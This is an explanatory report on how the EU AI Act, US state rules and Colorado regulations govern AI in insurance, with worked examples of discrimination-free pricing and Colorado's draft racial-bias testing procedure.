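A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or likely behavior. Sorting customers by age or sex does not necessarily count, because it involves no prediction or judgment.

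A life underwriting score is profiling because it uses facts about an applicant to predict how likely that person is to die. Almost any system that assesses an individual's risk also does profiling, so the exceptions rarely apply to the models that point 5(c) covers. They mostly apply to supporting tools, such as document readers and search software. Even these tools lose the exception if they form part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences the decision. The Commission applies this rule to AI agents that work together through linked steps.

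The profiling rule can cover staff as well as customers. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find inconsistent hiring decisions. That use could qualify for an exception, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so the system stays high-risk. A life insurer's system would also stay high-risk if it checked underwriters' decisions in the same way.

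### What a high-risk system requires

If a life insurer builds and uses a model that scores applicants by their chance of dying during the policy, it has the duties of both a provider (the developer) and a deployer (the user). If it buys the model instead, the two sets of duties usually fall on different companies.

The provider's first duty is to manage risk from development until the system is no longer in use. The insurer has to identify how the score could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the model might lead the insurer to refuse people with a well-controlled illness that hardly shortens their lives. The insurer must reduce such risks, test the system against measures it chose in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

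The second duty is to use training and testing data that is relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. This is hard for a life insurer, because its records describe the customers its underwriters accepted and contain little about the people they turned away. The insurer must also check for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. When nothing else will work, it may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, provided it restricts access and deletes the data afterward.

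Before the system goes into use, the insurer also needs a technical file that explains how the model works, how developers trained it and how it performed in tests. The system must automatically log its operation and come with instructions that describe its limits.

The provider must also design the system so that a person can oversee it. An underwriter should be able to understand the score, notice when colleagues trust it too readily, overrule it, and stop the system. The system must be appropriately accurate, handle errors, and resist attacks. The provider chooses the accuracy measures and must state the results in the instructions.

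As the deployer, the insurer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if a serious risk appears. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. American consumer representatives have sought similar rights.

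Life and health insurers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system of this kind, which most private companies don't have to do. The assessment describes how and how often the insurer will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how humans will oversee it, and what the company will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The insurer sends the results to the supervising authority. Under the Model Bulletin, by contrast, an insurer keeps its risk assessment in its own files until an examiner asks for it.

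### Who checks and who enforces

No outsider has to approve the model before the insurer uses it. The provider checks its own system against the requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers it. Burning Cost points out that this process is much less onerous than most commentary suggests. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

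Like Colorado's attestation, the EU's version relies on the company's own statement, backed by the possibility of an inspection. It is more open in one respect, because the public can see most of the database of high-risk systems, while Colorado treats insurers' reports as trade secrets.

For insurers, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act, although a country may choose another body. Providers and deployers who break the main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except systems from financial institutions that their own supervisors already oversee.

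The Act therefore sets duties that apply across industries but leaves enforcement largely to each sector's own supervisors. A German life insurer would deal with the supervisor that already inspects its finances, much as a Pennsylvania insurer deals with its state commissioner. But state commissioners write much of the AI guidance they apply, while European supervisors will enforce rules that lawmakers wrote for all industries.

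### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in insurance, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes in the amendment for companies to prioritize, including one that lets insurers reuse parts of their privacy assessments in the fundamental-rights assessment.

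Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. They argued that starting on time would have raised companies' costs without good cause.

The Act presumes that a system that follows an official European standard complies with the matching duty. Without such standards, a life insurer has to guess what "sufficiently representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, traces the delays. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

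Banks, whose credit scoring systems are also listed in Annex III, welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Civil society groups instead urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The delay can deprive customers of protection for more than sixteen months because each added month lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date until its design changes significantly, so a life insurer that installs a scoring model in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new duties. The exemption covers a type of system rather than individual copies, so a vendor that sold a scoring model to one insurer before the starting date can sell the same unchanged model to others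 in 2029 under the exemption. Insurers update their models, but the amendment does not settle whether retraining one on newer data counts as a significant design change.

The missing standards were a real problem, and enforcing vague duties through authorities that did not yet exist would probably have produced uneven results. But an insurer does not need a standard to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system or to explain a refusal, so lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties.

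### EIOPA's opinion on the rest of insurance AI

Most insurance AI systems will not be high-risk under the Act, and the EU relies on insurance law to govern them. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates the national insurance supervisors but, like the NAIC, does not license insurers itself. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, issued in August 2025, explains to those supervisors how existing law applies to AI.

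DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) notes that the opinion adds no new rules. The opinion draws on Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' capital and governance; the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how companies sell policies; the GDPR; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer systems in finance. According to *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, a summary of the draft, the draft covered AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk.

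EIOPA expects an insurer to first judge how risky each system is, based on factors such as how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data are, how independently the system acts, and whether the insurance is compulsory. The insurer then chooses matching controls for fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. It should be able to explain results more simply to customers than to a supervisor. A program that sorts incoming mail needs few controls, far fewer than a model that prices compulsory car insurance.

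The US Model Bulletin takes much the same approach as the AI Act, and neither text gives a numerical test for bias.

A state commissioner sends the bulletin directly to insurers, while EIOPA addressed its opinion to supervisors, who decide how to apply it to companies. The bulletin also covers an insurer's riskiest systems, which EIOPA left to the AI Act.

Because of the delay, that choice has left a gap. Since August 2025, supervisors have had guidance on car insurers' pricing models but not on life insurers' models, which the EU considers more dangerous. Until December 2027, only existing insurance, privacy and discrimination laws cover life and health pricing. Insurers can voluntarily apply the opinion to those models, and a supervisor would have good reason to ask why an insurer had not.

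### Is a GLM AI?

Both the US state rules and the EU's AI Act have to define AI, and the hardest case for insurers is the generalized linear model (GLM). In a typical pricing GLM, actuaries choose the factors, such as the driver's age and the type of car, and a computer estimates from past claims how much each one raises or lowers the expected cost. A base price of €400 might rise by 30% for a young driver and then fall by 10% for a small car, which gives €468. The formula stays the same until the actuaries fit it again.

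The dispute in Europe is over whether generalized linear models (GLMs) "infer". The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded some systems that use established methods such as linear and logistic regression to speed up or approximate mathematical optimization, describing them as basic data processing. GLMs include both methods, so insurers can argue that their GLM pricing models are not AI. Burning Cost lists gradient boosting, neural networks and random forests, but not GLMs, as the life pricing methods that the Act covers.

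The argument on the other side is that a GLM learns from past data to predict new customers' costs, as many machine-learning systems do with more complicated formulas. The Commission's exclusion was about optimization, and an insurer's model predicts who will cost more rather than optimizing a known calculation. Since the guidelines do not bind the courts, the question could stay open until the EU's Court of Justice decides a case.

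The Actuarial Association of Europe took a middle position in October 2025. It argued that generalized linear models (GLMs) should not be high-risk by default because they are interpretable and under professional oversight, but it accepted high-risk treatment for uses that directly determine access, pricing or coverage. Many pricing GLMs directly determine prices, so they would still be high-risk under this position. In July 2026, Hadjistyllis told the association's members that the Commission's guidelines would determine whether life and health pricing models fall under the high-risk rules (*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

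The interpretability argument is partly right, because discrimination is easier to investigate in a readable model. An actuary can see in a GLM that a certain postcode adds 15% to the price, which is much harder to find in a neural network. But the actuary can't tell from that number whether the postcode predicts claims because of local hospitals or because of who lives there. A GLM can discriminate through a proxy for a forbidden trait just as a complex model can, so interpretability doesn't make discrimination less likely.

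American regulators have been inconsistent about whether GLMs count as AI. The NAIC's surveys differed on this, and the Supplement counts GLMs separately. The Model Bulletin defines AI more broadly than the EU Act and does not require a system to infer anything, so GLMs easily fit its definition. The question hardly matters in Colorado, because the regulation there depends on the data a model uses, not on its complexity.

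Whether a GLM counts as AI matters more in Europe. An American car insurer usually has to file its rates, so the commissioner can question a GLM even if no one calls it AI. Solvency II generally prevents EU countries from requiring insurers to submit their prices for approval. If a life insurer's GLM is not AI, the high-risk duties don't apply to it, and regulators don't routinely review the insurer's prices instead. That would also give life insurers a reason to keep or return to GLMs, which might make prices easier to explain but would not make them fairer.

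### Four systems under three sets of rules

The table compares how the EU Act, the Model Bulletin and Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 treat four common systems. The Colorado regulation applies only when an insurer uses external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS). The EU column follows the Commission's draft guidelines.

| System | EU AI Act | Model Bulletin | Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
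| Life underwriting score | High-risk, with duties from December 2, 2027 | Covered | Covered if it uses ECDIS |
| Car insurance pricing GLM | Not high-risk, and possibly not AI | Probably covered | Covered if it uses ECDIS, such as telematics |
| Health-claim review tool | Not high-risk | Covered | Exempt if it uses only medical records and policy terms |
| Customer chatbot | Must make clear that it is a machine | Covered, with lighter controls | Usually exempt |

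Of the four, only the life underwriting score carries heavy obligations in the EU. Whether Colorado's regulation applies depends on the data the score uses. It already applies if the score uses purchased credit data, but probably does not if the score relies only on the application form and a medical exam, even though the applicant has just as much to lose.

The car insurance GLM, by contrast, is not on the EU's high-risk list, whatever data or method the insurer uses, even though its price affects many more people. Burning Cost (2026) initially misread this, and in a March 2026 post it corrected its earlier claim that Annex III covered motor and property pricing. Colorado's regulation already covers a GLM that uses a credit score or driving data.

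Both binding regimes are weak on the health-claim tool, even though a wrong result could leave a patient with a large bill. The EU's high-risk entry covers only underwriting and pricing, and Colorado's regulation excludes the patient's medical records from ECDIS. The bulletin does cover the tool, but only as guidance on top of claims law. In Europe, the insurer must still obey the GDPR, which restricts important decisions made entirely by software, and supervisors can apply EIOPA's opinion.

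The EU rule for the chatbot is more concrete than the bulletin's, and it already applies. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the Omnibus did not postpone the general transparency duties that began on August 2, 2026. The bulletin has no disclosure rule specific to chatbots, only a general expectation of notice to consumers, but a chatbot that misdescribes a policy could put the company in breach of unfair trade practices law. The chatbot's EU tier can also change with its use. If a life insurer uses it to ask applicants about their health and passes the answers to a scoring model, the Commission's draft would treat the two as one high-risk system wherever their joint output materially influences the decision.

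## What "unfair discrimination" means in insurance

Every insurance pricing model treats people differently. A life insurer charges a 60-year-old more than a 30-year-old, a car insurer raises the price after two crashes, and few customers find either unfair. Regulators therefore need a definition of which differences are unfair, and state rating laws, Colorado's statute and EU equality law each use a different one.

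### Four notions of unfairness

Under actuarial fairness, each customer's premium equals the expected cost of that customer's claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes this as the traditional benchmark for insurance prices. A driver expected to claim $500 a year pays $500, before expenses and profit. Charging two equally risky drivers different prices violates this standard, as does charging a safe driver and a dangerous one the same price. The standard doesn't protect any group, so it would favor pricing by religion if religion predicted car crashes.

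Disparate treatment means pricing by a forbidden trait, or deliberately using another factor to target the same people. A separate price table for Black applicants is an example of the first. Redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods, is an example of the second. European law and many actuaries call the first kind direct discrimination.

A rule that never mentions race has a disparate impact if it hurts one racial group much more than others, regardless of intent. Where US law lets people sue over this, as in employment, the employer can defend the rule as a business necessity, but loses if another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm.

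Proxy discrimination is narrower than disparate impact. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define it as a disparate impact that is part of what makes a neutral factor useful to the company. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group campaigning for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these variants. Using membership to set prices is therefore proxy discrimination based on genetic information, even if nobody at the company knows the Facebook group matters.

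The same factor also costs Black customers more, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for race, because membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer added each customer's race to the model. If the insurer added genetic test results instead, membership would probably no longer predict claims. The clearest way to separate proxy discrimination from disparate impact is to add the forbidden trait to the model and check whether the other factor still predicts claims.

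### Which law uses which

State rating laws combine actuarial fairness with a ban on disparate treatment. Price differences must reflect differences in expected cost, and states also bar insurers from using certain traits, such as race, even if those traits predict claims. According to Prince and Schwarcz, the "unfairly discriminatory" standard on its own requires only an actuarial relationship between the data and projected claims. A ZIP code that predicts claims because of who lives there would meet that standard. They also report that state insurance laws do not allow lawsuits over disparate impact. The federal Fair Housing Act has been a possible basis for such lawsuits against home insurers, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act is one of the obstacles.

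States do act against some proxies. The NAIC's 2017 handbook told examiners to look for any factor that is an obvious stand-in for a prohibited trait and then ask whether it is demonstrably related to losses. Some states ban particular factors, such as credit scores. Washington State's regulators moved against credit-based scores because they were concerned that the scores stand in for race and income, according to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025). The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bars health insurers from using family medical history as well as genetic test results.

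Colorado's SB21-169 uses a standard closer to disparate impact, limited by actuarial fairness. Its "reasonable correlation" test weighs a group's worse outcome against losses and costs, and doesn't require proof that a factor works as a proxy.

EU law is strictest on disparate treatment by sex. Directive 2004/113 requires unisex premiums and benefits, but its Article 5(2) let member states keep an exception for actuarially fair pricing by sex where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to the case record *CJEU* from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. *Injustice by Generalization* recounts the complaint of two Belgian men who paid more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. They and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of the exception. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck the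 exception down, with effect from December 21, 2012.

In Test-Achats, insurers charged men more because men die earlier on average. The Court held that insurers must stop doing this, even though the statistics were accurate.

The ruling left open whether insurers could use factors that merely correlate with sex. European Commission guidelines from December 2011 allow them, according to Mondaq, as long as each is a true risk factor in its own right. An insurer can charge more for powerful cars, even if more men drive them, because they cost more to insure whoever the driver is. The test works for factors that are clearly either risk factors or proxies for sex, but it is harder to apply to the many that are both.

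### A worked example

Suppose an insurer sells car insurance to two groups, A and B, and the law forbids pricing by group. Half its customers live in the city and half in the country, and each group makes up half of all drivers. All amounts are in dollars per year.

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a group A driver | 500 | 300 |
| Expected cost of a group B driver | 700 | 500 |
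| Group B's share of drivers | 80% | 20% |
| Price from a model that never sees the group | 660 | 340 |
| "Discrimination-free" price | 600 | 400 |

Write μ(x, d) for the expected cost of a driver who lives in place x and belongs to group d. A model that never sees the group can only learn the average cost in each place:

blind price(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

P(d | x) is group d's share of the drivers in place x. The formula gives 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700 = 660 in the city and 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 340 in the country.

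Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, change one term. They keep the expected costs but weight them by each group's share of all drivers, wherever the driver lives:

discrimination-free price(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d)

The city price becomes 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 700 = 600, and the country price becomes 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 500 = 400.

The difference of 60 arises because the blind model treats city driving as a sign of belonging to group B, which adds 200 to a driver's expected cost in either place. Group B's share is 30 percentage points higher in the city than among all drivers, so the blind model charges city drivers 30% of 200, or 60, too much. In the country the share is 30 points lower, so the model charges 60 too little. Within either group, city driving costs 200 more than country driving. The blind model charges 320 more, and the extra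 120 comes from the difference in group B's share between the two places.

So location is both a true risk factor and a proxy. The Commission's test would let the insurer use it but gives no way to separate the 200 from the 120. If the groups are men and women, the blind model also satisfies the EU's unisex rule. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) expresses that rule as an equation in which a man and a woman with the same profile pay the same price, and any model that leaves out sex satisfies it.

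Now take a second insurer with the same drivers, except that group B makes up 20% of its city customers and 80% of its country customers. Its blind model would charge 540 and 460. The risk of driving in the city hasn't changed, only the mix of customers. *What is fair?* (2024), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, bases its formal definition on this comparison. If two portfolios differ only in how the protected trait and the other factors are related, a price free of proxy discrimination is the same in both. The averaging formula meets this definition because it gives prices of 600 and 400 at both insurers.

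Proxy discrimination changes prices only if the other factors reveal something about the group and the group affects expected cost after the model has taken those factors into account. If drivers in groups A and B had the same expected cost as each other in both the city and the country, leaving group out of the model would not change prices, however segregated the two places were.

### What the fairer price leaves unequal

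Group B still pays more under the discrimination-free price. Since 80% of its members live in the city, they pay 560 on average, while group A pays 440. The gap is 120, down from 192 under the blind model, and is due entirely to where people live. If prices depended only on location, eliminating the gap would require charging everyone 500, which would ignore a real difference in risk.

The 2024 paper proves that, in general, a price that avoids proxy discrimination can still fail the usual tests of equal outcomes, and a price that passes those tests can still involve proxy discrimination. A regulator has to choose whether to forbid proxy discrimination or unequal outcomes, or forbid both and accept conflicts between the two rules.

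SB21-169 can be read either way. Group B's members cost the insurer $660 on average and group A's $340, a gap of $320. A regulator who compares the blind model's $192 price gap with this cost gap would find that group B is undercharged relative to its costs. A regulator who compares it with the $120 that location explains would find $72 of unexplained harm to group B. The phrase "reasonable correlation" does not settle which comparison is right. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) interprets Colorado's draft testing rule as a test for proxy discrimination, which favors the stricter comparison.

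The formula treats the whole group difference of 200 as something the insurer may not charge for, whatever the cause. If group B drivers drove more miles, recording mileage would be better than averaging, because those in group B who drive little would then pay less. The formula can also collect less than the insurer needs to cover claims. In an example with smokers and non-smokers, Lindholm and colleagues' formula collected 110.77 for claims of 112, and they had to adjust the weights to close the gap. The totals match in the car example only because group B adds the same 200 in both places.

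The formula also protects whichever group costs more to insure, regardless of how that group was treated in the past. Lindholm and colleagues say it doesn't seek to correct past or present injustice, so prices of 600 and 400 will not satisfy someone who objects to prices that reflect segregated housing.

### The case for judging outcomes

An outcome standard judges a model by the prices and decisions each protected group receives, whatever data went into the model. The argument for this standard draws on Prince and Schwarcz and on consumer advocates.

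1. The law forbids insurers to charge people more because of certain traits, even when those traits predict claims.
2. A model with enough data can reproduce a trait's effect through other factors, though it never sees the trait and nobody intends it.
3. Regulators cannot prevent this by inspecting the list of inputs.
4. The effect shows up in results, as higher prices or more refusals for the protected group.
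5. Insurers should therefore have to measure results by group, and explain or remove the gaps that risk does not account for.

The claim about the law holds for race in most states and for sex in the EU, but not for traits that no law protects, which in many places include income.

Whether a model reproduces a forbidden trait depends on the data. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI virtually inevitable, but only when the trait helps predict claims in a way that nothing else in the data captures more directly. Genetic variants plausibly meet that condition. For race, it is an open question in each line of insurance, since income, roads or access to doctors may explain the differences in claims if the insurer can measure them. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports evidence from a real car insurance portfolio,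 in which standard models would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority. In contrast, Schwarcz and two co-authors found in 2017 that credit-based scores at one car insurer did not act as a proxy for income.

The strongest point is that a model denied one input can use others in its place. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model without access to genetic tests and visits to genetic counselors can use a related social media page. If it loses race and hairstyle, it can use streaming habits or purchases of hair products. Combinations of dozens of harmless facts can do the same, and nobody reading the list of inputs would notice. The exception is a rule that allows only a few approved factors. The federal Affordable Care Act lets health insurers vary premiums only by family size, area, age and smoking. For car insurance, California starts from driving record, mileage and years of experience,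 and its commissioner can approve more factors. Such rules work, but they make machine learning nearly useless for setting premiums.

A gap in prices does not show why the gap exists. The Consumer Federation of America's *Colorado Bill to Address Discriminatory Insurance Pricing Heads to Governor Polis's Desk* (2021) reports quotes from ten of Colorado's largest car insurers for a 35-year-old with a perfect driving record. The average quote was $592 a year with excellent credit and $1,020, or 72% more, with poor credit. The federation argues that Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans bear more of this extra cost because their credit scores are lower on average. The figures make a disparate impact very likely, but they cannot show whether credit predicts claims for its own reasons or partly because it stands in for race. Testing that would require adding race to the insurers' models, which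 nobody did.

Prince and Schwarcz accept that this is true of outcome data in general. They still want companies to publish the data, because a large gap in a setting where the trait is likely to affect costs helps investigators decide where to look. Mortgage lenders in the US already report the race, sex and income of applicants, and researchers have used those records to find redlining.

### Objections, and how far the replies go

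An insurer can object that equal outcomes would break its legal duty to price by risk. This objection is very strong against strict equality. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which the protected trait adds nothing to the prediction of claims once the insurer knows the other factors. A price based on those factors still fails all three standard tests of group fairness. The simplest test, demographic parity, requires the same distribution of prices in every group. It would force an insurer to drop a risk factor that happened to correlate with the trait among its customers, while a competitor with a different mix of customers could keep the factor.

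But SB21-169 does not require equal prices, and the duty to price by risk was never absolute. Prince and Schwarcz reply that proxy discrimination can arise only where lawmakers have already forbidden an accurate distinction. Letting a model restore that distinction for the sake of accuracy defeats the law.

Most of the cross-subsidy that critics complain about, in which some customers pay for others' claims, likewise comes from the ban on pricing by group, which the insurer must obey in any case. Under the discrimination-free price, a group A driver pays on average $100 more than the expected cost and a group B driver $100 less, but the blind model already shifts $64 in the same direction. In a simulated health insurance example from the 2024 paper, most of the loss of accuracy also came from leaving out sex. The average squared error was 100 when the model used sex, 197 when it did not,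 and 218 when the proxy effect was removed as well.

Adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the remaining ones cost more than they pay, is harder to answer. Say one insurer starts charging city drivers 600 and country drivers 400, while its rival keeps charging 660 and 340. Country drivers can save 60 by switching to the rival, and the rival's city drivers can save 60 by switching to the fairer insurer. The fairer insurer ends up with city drivers who pay 600 and cost 660. No company can afford to do this alone, so a rule has to bind every insurer in the market.

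Even then, country drivers would pay 400 for cover that costs 340 on average, and some might buy less of it. Compulsory car insurance limits that, but life insurance is usually voluntary. Prince and Schwarcz concede that strict limits on pricing factors have worked in markets where people had to buy insurance, or were meant to. They also report that insurers respond by finding other ways to attract low-risk customers, such as one insurer's square-dancing event aimed at healthy seniors.

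Prince and Schwarcz most sharply criticize ordinary disparate impact law, which they think would fail against AI. An insurer could easily defend a proxy as a business necessity because it predicts claims, and a plaintiff would struggle to find an alternative that predicts as well. An outcome standard that excuses any gap matched by losses has the same weakness, as the generous reading of SB21-169 shows. To fix this, Prince and Schwarcz suggest fitting the model with the forbidden trait included and then giving every customer the population average for that trait. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published this method in 2011, and Lindholm and colleagues describe it as essentially the same as their own. Another suggestion is to require a plausible causal story for the factors that matter most. A life insurer that scores photographs could defend charging more for stained teeth, which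 suggest smoking, but not for a hairstyle.

### The missing data

To compute 600 and 400, the insurer has to know that group B drivers cost 200 more, which requires knowing which past customers belonged to group B. Most insurers have no record of their customers' race, and Prince and Schwarcz report that most states bar them from collecting it. These rules keep race from being a direct input to the model, but they also prevent the insurer from checking whether race affects the model indirectly.

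Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, offer a partial solution with a neural network that needs the trait for only some customers and learns to predict it for the rest. On simulated data, it did much better than a model trained only on the customers with complete records. But someone still has to collect the trait from a good sample of customers, and in real data the customers whose trait is missing may differ from the others in ways that affect the predictions.

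Collecting data on customers' race has risks. Prince and Schwarcz worry that an insurer that learns how strongly race predicts claims may be tempted to use race, that customers may find the question insulting, and that courts may treat the calculation itself as racial discrimination. An insurer that prefers not to ask has to estimate each customer's race, usually from name and address, before it can run any tests.

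## How insurers are asked to test for discrimination

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule on how life insurers should test their underwriting for racial discrimination. The Division still has not adopted the rule. It specifies details that other regulators leave to the company, including the type of regression and how large a gap between racial groups matters. Since insurers rarely know their customers' race, the procedure starts by estimating it.

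### Estimating race from a name and an address

Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, said in 2021 that insurers could test for discriminatory outcomes without collecting data on race, according to JD Supra's *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework*. The Division's answer to the missing data is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts from the racial makeup of people with a given surname, taken from census tables, and adjusts it for the person's first name and neighborhood. For someone with surname s and first name f who lives in neighborhood g, the estimated probability of belonging to group r is:

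P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ [sum over every group k of P(k | s) × P(f | k) × P(g | k)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. P(f | r) is the share of the group's members who have that first name, and P(g | r) is the share who live in that neighborhood. Dividing by the sum makes the groups' probabilities add up to 1.

Here is an invented applicant in a population with only two groups.

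| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Frequency of the first name in the group | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Share of the group living in this neighborhood | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Product | 0.00000012 | 0.00000072 |
| Estimated probability | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The surname alone favors group A, with odds of 2 to 3 for group B. But the first name is three times as common in group B as in group A, and members of group B are three times as likely to live in the neighborhood. Together, the first name and neighborhood multiply the odds of group B by nine, to 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

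The multiplication assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated within each group. If group B members with this first name tend to live in this neighborhood, the method counts the same clue twice, and 0.86 is too high.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a forerunner of the method that used only surnames and addresses, according to an appendix in the DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*. Ioan Voicu of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, added first names and validated the result in a 2018 paper. The Division's draft is therefore slightly wrong to credit the method to RAND.

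If the estimates are well calibrated, about 86 of every 100 people who score 0.86 belong to group B. An insurer can label all 100 as group B and mislabel about 14, or count each person as 0.86 of a member of B and 0.14 of a member of A. *Protecting consumers* (2024), by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, pointed out that the draft does not make clear which method to use. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional body, told the Division that this choice, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could lead to different conclusions about whether a company discriminates.

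The draft has four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white. It has none for Native Americans or people of more than one race. Like the governance regulation, it leaves out the other traits the statute protects. According to Milliman, the Division started with race and ethnicity because a statistical method exists for inferring them from data insurers already hold.

### Colorado's draft, step by step

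The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* covers the decision to accept an applicant and the price. It applies to life insurers that use ECDIS, meaning outside data such as credit scores, or models built on those data. Each insurer would estimate the race of everyone who has applied since it began using the data or models, then run two tests every year on the applications it decided using them.

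For approvals, the insurer fits a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × API + controls

Here p is the probability that the insurer approves the application. Each race variable equals 1 for applicants in that category and 0 for everyone else, so b₂ measures the difference between Black and white applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays out), age, gender and tobacco use.

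The insurer next checks whether any racial difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. That means a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if race made no difference. If the gap is not significant, testing stops. Otherwise, the insurer converts the gap into percentage points and continues testing only if it is at least five points.

The table runs three invented insurers through these steps. For simplicity it leaves out the controls.

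| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap | p-value | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 8,000, of whom 90% approved | 1,000, of whom 84% approved | 6 points | Below 0.001 | Test the variables |
| Insurer 2 | 8,000, of whom 90% approved | 1,000, of whom 86% approved | 4 points | Below 0.001 | Stop |
| Insurer 3 | 800, of whom 90% approved | 100, of whom 84% approved | 6 points | About 0.07 | Stop |

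Insurers 1 and 3 decline applicants at identical rates, but Insurer 3 has too few applicants for the gap to be statistically significant. If it declined one more of its 100 Black applicants, the p-value would fall to about 0.04, and the company would move on to the next stage of testing.

For prices, the insurer fits a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of face amount, with the same race variables and optional controls. The significance check again compares each group with white customers, but the size check compares the group's premium rate with the average for all policies, using a threshold of at least 5% above that average. The average includes the group that may be paying too much.

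Suppose white customers pay $10.00 per $1,000 and Black customers pay $10.80. If Black customers hold a tenth of the policies, the average is $10.08, and they pay 7% more than average. If they hold half, the average is $10.40, they pay less than 4% more than average, and testing stops. The overcharge is the same in both cases, but the company with a larger share of Black customers passes. Comparing each group with white customers in both checks would remove the problem.

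An insurer that fails either size check must find out which variables are responsible. It fits two more regressions of the same outcome on all its variables, including traditional ones such as medical history, first without race and then with it. If the coefficient of any ECDIS variable differs between the two, that variable and any model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to correct the problem and show that the correction worked.

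Only ECDIS variables can fail the test. The draft's list of traditional factors includes prescription history, income stated on the application, and adult felony convictions that bear directly on mortality. If adding race to the regression sharply changed the coefficient for felony convictions, the insurer would not have to act.

Each April, the insurer would send the Division a report with the test results, the name and version of every model it tested, the share of applicants in each racial category, and any corrections. Insurers that did not comply would face the same penalties as under the governance regulation.

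### What the variable test would catch

Comparing coefficients with and without race is a standard way to look for a proxy. In the previous section's car insurance example, adding the group to a regression of claims cuts the extra cost of city driving from $320 to $200. For a linear regression the relationship is exact:

coefficient without the group = coefficient with the group + (effect of the group × difference in group B's share)

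In the example, that is 320 = 200 + (200 × 0.6).

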